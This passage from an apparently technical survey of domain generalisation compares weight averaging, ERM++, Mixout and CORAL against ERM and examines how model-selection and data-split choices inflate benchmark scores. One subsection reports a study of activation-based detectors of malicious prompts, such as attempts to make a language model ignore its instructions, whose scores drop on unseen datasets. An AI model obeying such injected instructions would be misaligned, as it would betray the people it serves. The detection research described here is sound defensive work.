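Motion-sensor data is further removed from photographs. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. The first of two tests used each of six datasets in turn as the test domain. The second used four phone positions as the domains: shin, thigh, upper arm and waist.

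Napoli and Borin compared ERM with twelve other training objectives on four networks, with three seeds each. They tried the same two learning rates for every objective and also searched grids of the settings specific to the alternatives. They chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy on held-out people from the training domains.

No alternative significantly beat ERM in either test, and several were significantly worse when the dataset changed. The largest gain across datasets was a non-significant 0.8 points, from ERM++, a strengthened training recipe for ERM. If anything, the larger search should have helped the alternatives, so these results are good evidence that parity with ERM extends beyond images.

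Changing the network helped more. DDG, a modification that mixes several sets of filters differently for each input, gained a significant 1.4 points across datasets. Napoli and Borin then tried all 260 combinations of objective, starting weights and network modification. The best one beat plain ERM by 2.9 points across datasets and by 4.9 across phone positions.

These two figures overstate the gain that a user could expect. Napoli and Borin chose settings within each combination without test labels, but they ranked the 260 combinations by test accuracy, so the top result is partly due to luck. Luck does not explain everything, because all ten of the best combinations across datasets use DDG, which was only one of four options for the network. Averaging ERM++ with DDG over all five kinds of starting weights gives more cautious estimates of the gains, 2.3 and 4.3 points.

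Much of the gain across datasets also comes from one weak network, a small transformer. With plain ERM, it scored 63.0%, while the best of the four networks scored 70.8%. ERM++ and DDG together raised the transformer's accuracy by more than nine points. Since the average gain over the four networks was 2.9 points, the other three gained less than one point on average. Someone already using the best network would have little reason to expect an improvement.

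Napoli and Borin argue that better model selection could achieve more. For the ten best pipelines that used all three kinds of change, they compared the checkpoints chosen on the training domains with those that did best on the test domain:

| Test | Gain over ERM, chosen on training domains (points) | Gain over ERM, chosen on the test domain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| New phone position | 2.0 | 7.6 |

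They conclude that the usual selection rule recovers only 53% and 26% of the available gain. But the second column reports the checkpoint with the best test score out of 100, so it would be higher even if all the checkpoints were equally good. The size of the difference suggests that better rules could help, especially across phone positions, but a rule without test labels is unlikely to recover all of it.

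### When the split itself inflates the score

A different kind of shrinkage appears when researchers test on held-out domains instead of a random split. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. The prompts came from 18 datasets. After merging two similar datasets, Fomin compared five-fold cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test data, with testing on an entire dataset excluded from training.

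The scores are AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the patient-record experiments:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstates performance on a new dataset by roughly 8 to 17 points. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can therefore often label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, but this doesn't work for datasets it wasn't trained on.

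Some of the AUC gap may arise because leave-one-dataset-out testing pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ. But accuracy on individual datasets, which does not depend on pooling, also fell. On the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin found drops of 1.2 to 25.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B, although the two tests did not use identical prompts.

This is a different quantity from a method's gain over ERM. Let $A_{\text{mixed}}(m)$ be the score of method $m$ when training and test data come from the same domains, and $A_{\text{new}}(m)$ its score on a new domain. Then

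$$\text{inflation from the split} = A_{\text{mixed}}(m) - A_{\text{new}}(m),$$

$$\text{gain over the baseline} = A_{\text{new}}(m) - A_{\text{new}}(\text{ERM}).$$

The inflation of one method's score between two tests is different from the gain of one method over another on the same test. Suppose a new classifier scored 0.999 under cross-validation and 0.940 on unseen datasets, against 0.996 and 0.912 for the Llama classifier. Cross-validation would inflate the new classifier's score by 5.9 points, yet its gain over the Llama classifier would be 2.8 points on unseen datasets and only 0.3 under cross-validation. Holding out whole datasets removes the inflation, but the 2.8-point gain could still come from better tuning of the new classifier, which could only be checked by tuning both classifiers the same way.

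## Which improvements survive a fair comparison?

Weight averaging has the best record. On the standard image datasets, averaging a network's weights over many training steps beats ERM by about two to three percentage points, even when researchers choose every setting using only the training domains. Better starting weights and longer training add further gains. Almost none of this improvement comes from comparing the training domains with one another, so it reflects better training in general. CORAL, the most successful invariance penalty, slightly outperforms ERM in some comparisons but not in others.

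### Why an average can beat its members

A training run passes through thousands of versions of a network, and ERM normally keeps one. Weight averaging takes $M$ versions with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and uses the network whose weights are their mean, $\bar\theta$. If the versions are close together, each one's output on an image $x$ is approximately

$$f(x,\theta_m) \approx f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_m-\bar\theta).$$

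The differences $\theta_m-\bar\theta$ sum to zero, so running the single averaged network gives nearly the same output as an ensemble, which runs all $M$ networks and averages their predictions.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split its expected squared error on a new domain into

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov} + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

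The bias is the error the networks share. The variance measures how much one network's predictions change from run to run, and the covariance measures how much two networks' predictions deviate in the same direction. The last term grows with the distance between the networks' weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.9 between checkpoints from one run and 0.6 between separate runs. Averaging 20 checkpoints from one run lowers the variable part of the error from 1 to about 0.91. Averaging 20 separate runs lowers it to 0.62, and averaging 60 lowers it only slightly further, to 0.61.

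Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues prove that the variance in predictions across networks grows as test images become less like the training images. Networks that make the same predictions on photographs may make different ones on sketches, so averaging has more variance to reduce there. Averaging cannot lower the bias, because if every network relies on colour in Coloured MNIST, their average does too. Averaging did not help on that dataset in the paper's experiments.

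### SWAD and the size of its lead

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights from every training step between a start and an end point, both chosen using the loss on validation images from the training domains. Averaging starts when the loss is the lowest of three successive measurements. It ends when six measurements in a row exceed that loss by more than 30% (20% on VLCS).

SWAD averaged 66.9% over the five datasets of natural images and drawings, compared with 63.3% for ERM in DomainBed. But Cha and colleagues searched a narrower range of settings than DomainBed did and trained three times as long on DomainNet. When they reran ERM under these conditions, it averaged 64.2%, which cut SWAD's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7. On DomainNet, ERM rose from 40.9% to 44.0%, closing more than half of the gap to SWAD's 46.5%.

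SWAD also beats ERM in all three leaderboards by Yu and colleagues, by 3.3 points with the supervised ResNet-50 (72.9% to 69.6%), 3.3 with the self-supervised one (69.0% to 65.7%) and 2.0 with the ViT (73.8% to 71.8%). The supervised SWAD score comes largely from SWAD's own paper, while the ERM score uses the shorter DomainNet training. With the rerun ERM scores from the SWAD paper, that lead falls to 2.8 points. The other two leads are better evidence because Yu and colleagues ran both methods with the same number of settings. SWAD was ahead on all five datasets in both comparisons. Treating each dataset as one observation gives 95% intervals for the lead of 1.0 to 5.5 points with the self-supervised ResNet-50 and 0.6 to 3.3 points with the ViT.

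Researchers disagree about why SWAD works. Cha and colleagues credit flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Ramé and colleagues object that SAM, an optimiser that seeks flat minima directly, does worse than SWAD. SAM averaged 64.5% and SWAD 66.9%, while combining them gave 65.5%. Cha and colleagues measured flatter minima for SWAD than for SAM, so these scores do not refute the flatness account. But they also suspect that SAM makes the versions of the model that SWAD averages too similar, which fits the variance account better than the flatness account.

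### Less to choose, less to lose

*Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) drops SWAD's search for a start and end point. It averages the weights from soon after training starts until training ends, and validates the averaged network. In tests by Ramé and colleagues, this moving average scored 66.6% and ERM 64.6%, so the simpler scheme keeps most of SWAD's gain. When Teterwak and colleagues started from a CLIP model, the moving average scored 73.6%, SWAD 72.2% and ERM 65.5%. They suggest that choosing SWAD's interval on the training domains overfits to those domains, though they did not tune the methods equally.

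Averaging also makes validation accuracy a better guide to which checkpoint to keep. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy over the course of each run on TerraIncognita:

| Test camera | Ordinary network | Averaged network |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Part of the increase may arise only because both accuracies of an averaged network rise smoothly during training. Even so, a badly chosen checkpoint loses less accuracy when the curve is smooth.

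A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose $k$ candidates have test accuracies with standard deviation $\sigma$, and these have correlation $\rho$ with the validation scores. If both are normally distributed, choosing by validation instead of by test labels costs on average

$$(1-\rho)\,\sigma\,m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal numbers, about 1.9 for 20 candidates. With $\sigma = 2$ points and $\rho = 0.2$, the cost is 3.0 points. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, it is 0.2 points. With a single candidate it is zero. A method that needs careful tuning therefore loses much of its oracle score under a fair rule, while a method with little to tune never had that advantage.

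Averaging solves only part of the selection problem. Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy remained a poor guide for choosing among independently trained networks. They also chose to start averaging early after seeing that this improved accuracy on new domains, so their fixed starting point relies partly on test information. But one default that works across several datasets and networks leaves much less room for luck than a separate search for each test domain.

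### Averaging separate runs

DomainBed's search trains 20 networks for each test domain and discards 19 of them. DiWA (diverse weight averaging), the method that Ramé and colleagues propose, averages the weights of all 20, taking from each run the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. All runs start from the same pretrained weights. These are the averages over five datasets, with two ways of initialising the new last layer:

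| Method | Random last layer (%) | Last layer trained first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best run | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Moving average, best run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The best DiWA score is 1.1 points above SWAD's published result, but a moving average of one run reaches 67.1% with the same initialisation. Using 20 separate runs adds only 0.2 to 0.5 points to that. In the benchmark, this requires no extra training, because ERM's search trains the same networks. Someone who already knows good settings would have to train 20 networks instead of one.

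DiWA also needs a suitable search range. With extreme settings, the runs' weights can end up so far apart that their average does worse than the individual runs. Even with mild settings, a few bad runs pulled the 20-run average on TerraIncognita down to 48.9%, below the moving average of one run (49.9%). A version that adds a run only if validation accuracy does not fall reached 50.5%.

Ensemble of Averages combines both ideas. It trains six networks, keeps a moving average of each and averages their six predictions, so each prediction takes six times as much compute as with a single network. It scored 68.0%, about four points above ERM, while an ensemble of six ordinary networks scored 66.8%.

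### Improving the baseline itself

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) applies such improvements to ERM directly. It trains until validation accuracy stops improving, lowers the learning rate and repeats, for at most four times as many steps as DomainBed uses. It then trains again for the same number of steps on all the images, including the 20% that DomainBed sets aside for validation. ERM++ also starts from better ImageNet weights, trains the new last layer first and keeps a moving average of the model's weights.

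With ResNet-50, ERM++ scored 68.9%, compared with 64.2% for ERM. Its two training passes can take up to eight times as many steps as one DomainBed run, but it uses default values for the learning rate and similar settings, so it can still need less compute than a hyperparameter search with 20 draws. The validation images came only from the training domains. However, the starting weights were the ones that performed best in the ERM++ paper's own analysis. If "best" meant accuracy on the test domains, that choice is a mild form of test-domain selection.

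Other methods add much less to this baseline than to ordinary ERM:

| Added method | Lead over ERM (points) | Lead over ERM++ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| MIRO | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DiWA | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The drop for SWAD and DiWA is unsurprising because ERM++ already averages weights. SWAD's remaining gain of 0.3 points, measured without the second training pass, comes entirely from DomainNet, where it gained 3.9 points. On the other four datasets it lost about half a point on average. MIRO's drop is more informative because it suggests that ERM++ already preserves much of what MIRO protects in the pretrained network.

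In Napoli and Borin's 2026 smartphone benchmark, which also chose settings on the training domains, ERM++ had no significant average gain over ERM. Across all settings tried, however, 53% of ERM++ runs beat plain ERM, compared with 34% to 47% for the other eleven training objectives. ERM++ may have gained less here than on images because the networks started from random weights and had no pretrained features to preserve. Another 2026 result selected without test labels, MOOSA's 8.3-point lead on motor faults, is much larger, but it may come from combining vibration and sound better.

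### One run that imitates an ensemble

In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) seek the benefit of an ensemble from a single training run. At each step, they replace a new random 80% of a ResNet's convolutional filters with the pretrained originals and update only the rest. For vision transformers, they replace 90% of the weights in the affected layers. At test time, they use one network with rescaled weights to approximate the average over all possible replacements.

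The swapped filters need no weight updates, so a ResNet training run takes 0.73 times as many operations as one with ERM, by the paper's count. That count excludes the search for a swap rate. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues searched for settings separately for each method and set aside 20% of the training domains' images for validation. With ResNet-50, Mixout scored 69.1%, DiWA 69.0% and ERM 67.8%, but DiWA needed 18 runs.

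Mixout leads ERM by 1.3 points on average across five datasets, and 1.2 of those points come from TerraIncognita. Mixout beat ERM on all four TerraIncognita cameras, by 2.4 to 8.0 points with ResNet-50 and by 4.2 to 5.4 points with a small transformer, so the gain there is unlikely to be luck. On the other four datasets, its average lead with ResNet-50 was 0.2 points.

Giving ERM a moving average also narrows the gap. On OfficeHome, Mixout's lead over ERM fell from 1.7 points to about 1.0 with ResNet-50, and from 1.4 to 0.5 with the transformer, when both methods used a moving average. The ERM score of 67.8% is higher than SWAD's published 66.9%, which is another reason to compare a method only with a baseline from the same study.

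### Are the gains specific to new domains?

A method for domain generalisation should help more on new domains than on familiar ones. Writing $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{train}}$ for accuracy on unseen images from a new domain and from the training domains, the specific part of a method's gain is

$$\big[A_{\text{new}}(m)-A_{\text{new}}(\text{ERM})\big]-\big[A_{\text{train}}(m)-A_{\text{train}}(\text{ERM})\big].$$

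Cha and colleagues measured both accuracies on PACS, with separate images for validation and testing:

| Method | Training domains (%) | New domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary mixup | 97.3 | 84.8 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 97.6 | 83.8 |

SWAD gains 1.8 points over ERM on new domains and 1.1 on the training domains, so 0.7 points of its gain appear specific to new domains. But ERM already makes few errors on the training domains. SWAD removes about a third of those errors and only an eighth of the errors on new domains, so the experiment doesn't show that SWAD is especially suited to new domains. Improving on both is still useful, because CutMix improves almost as much as SWAD on the training domains but does worse than ERM on the new domain.

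SWAD also helps when there are no domain labels. When used to train on ImageNet, it raised ordinary test accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same classes, from 36.7% to 38.8%. The variance account predicts this larger gain on ImageNet-R. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues checked the account more directly using pairs of networks produced by different random swaps. The pairs disagreed on 28% of images from OfficeHome's training domains and on 43% from the unseen art domain, so averaging has more disagreement to remove on new data.

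SWAD, ERM++ and Mixout do not learn from the differences between domains. They use domain labels only to fill each batch with equal numbers of images from every training domain, as DomainBed's ERM does.

### What CORAL still adds

CORAL does use the differences between domains, and it is the penalty that most often stays ahead of ERM. Its lead depends on the starting weights and on how well the baseline does:

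| Comparison | ERM (%) | CORAL (%) | CORAL's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, five datasets | 63.3 | 64.6 | +1.3 |
| Both with SWAD | 66.9 | 67.3 | +0.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, self-supervised ResNet-50 | 65.7 | 67.8 | +2.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, self-supervised ViT | 71.8 | 71.9 | +0.1 |
| Teterwak and colleagues, CLIP | 65.5 | 65.0 | −0.5 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 67.3 | −0.5 |

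With SWAD, CORAL's lead shrinks by about two thirds, and its 95% interval over the five datasets runs from −0.2 to +1.0. The comparison may understate CORAL's benefit, because Cha and colleagues combined it with SWAD at its default settings. On smartphone data, only 41% of CORAL runs beat plain ERM, and CORAL was 1.2 points worse on average.

CORAL may still be useful for adding variety to a set of networks that are averaged together. On OfficeHome's art domain, Ramé and colleagues averaged 60 networks trained with ERM and reached 67.7% accuracy. With 60 networks trained with a mixture of ERM, inter-domain mixup and CORAL, they reached 69.1%. ERM and mixup without CORAL reached 68.9%, so most of the gain could come from mixup, and the comparison covers only one test domain.

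The stronger evidence for CORAL comes from Spawrious, where the background misleads the network and CORAL scored more than seven points higher than ERM. Averaging cannot remove a shortcut that all the averaged networks share, so on such data a penalty could bring gains that SWAD and similar methods do not.
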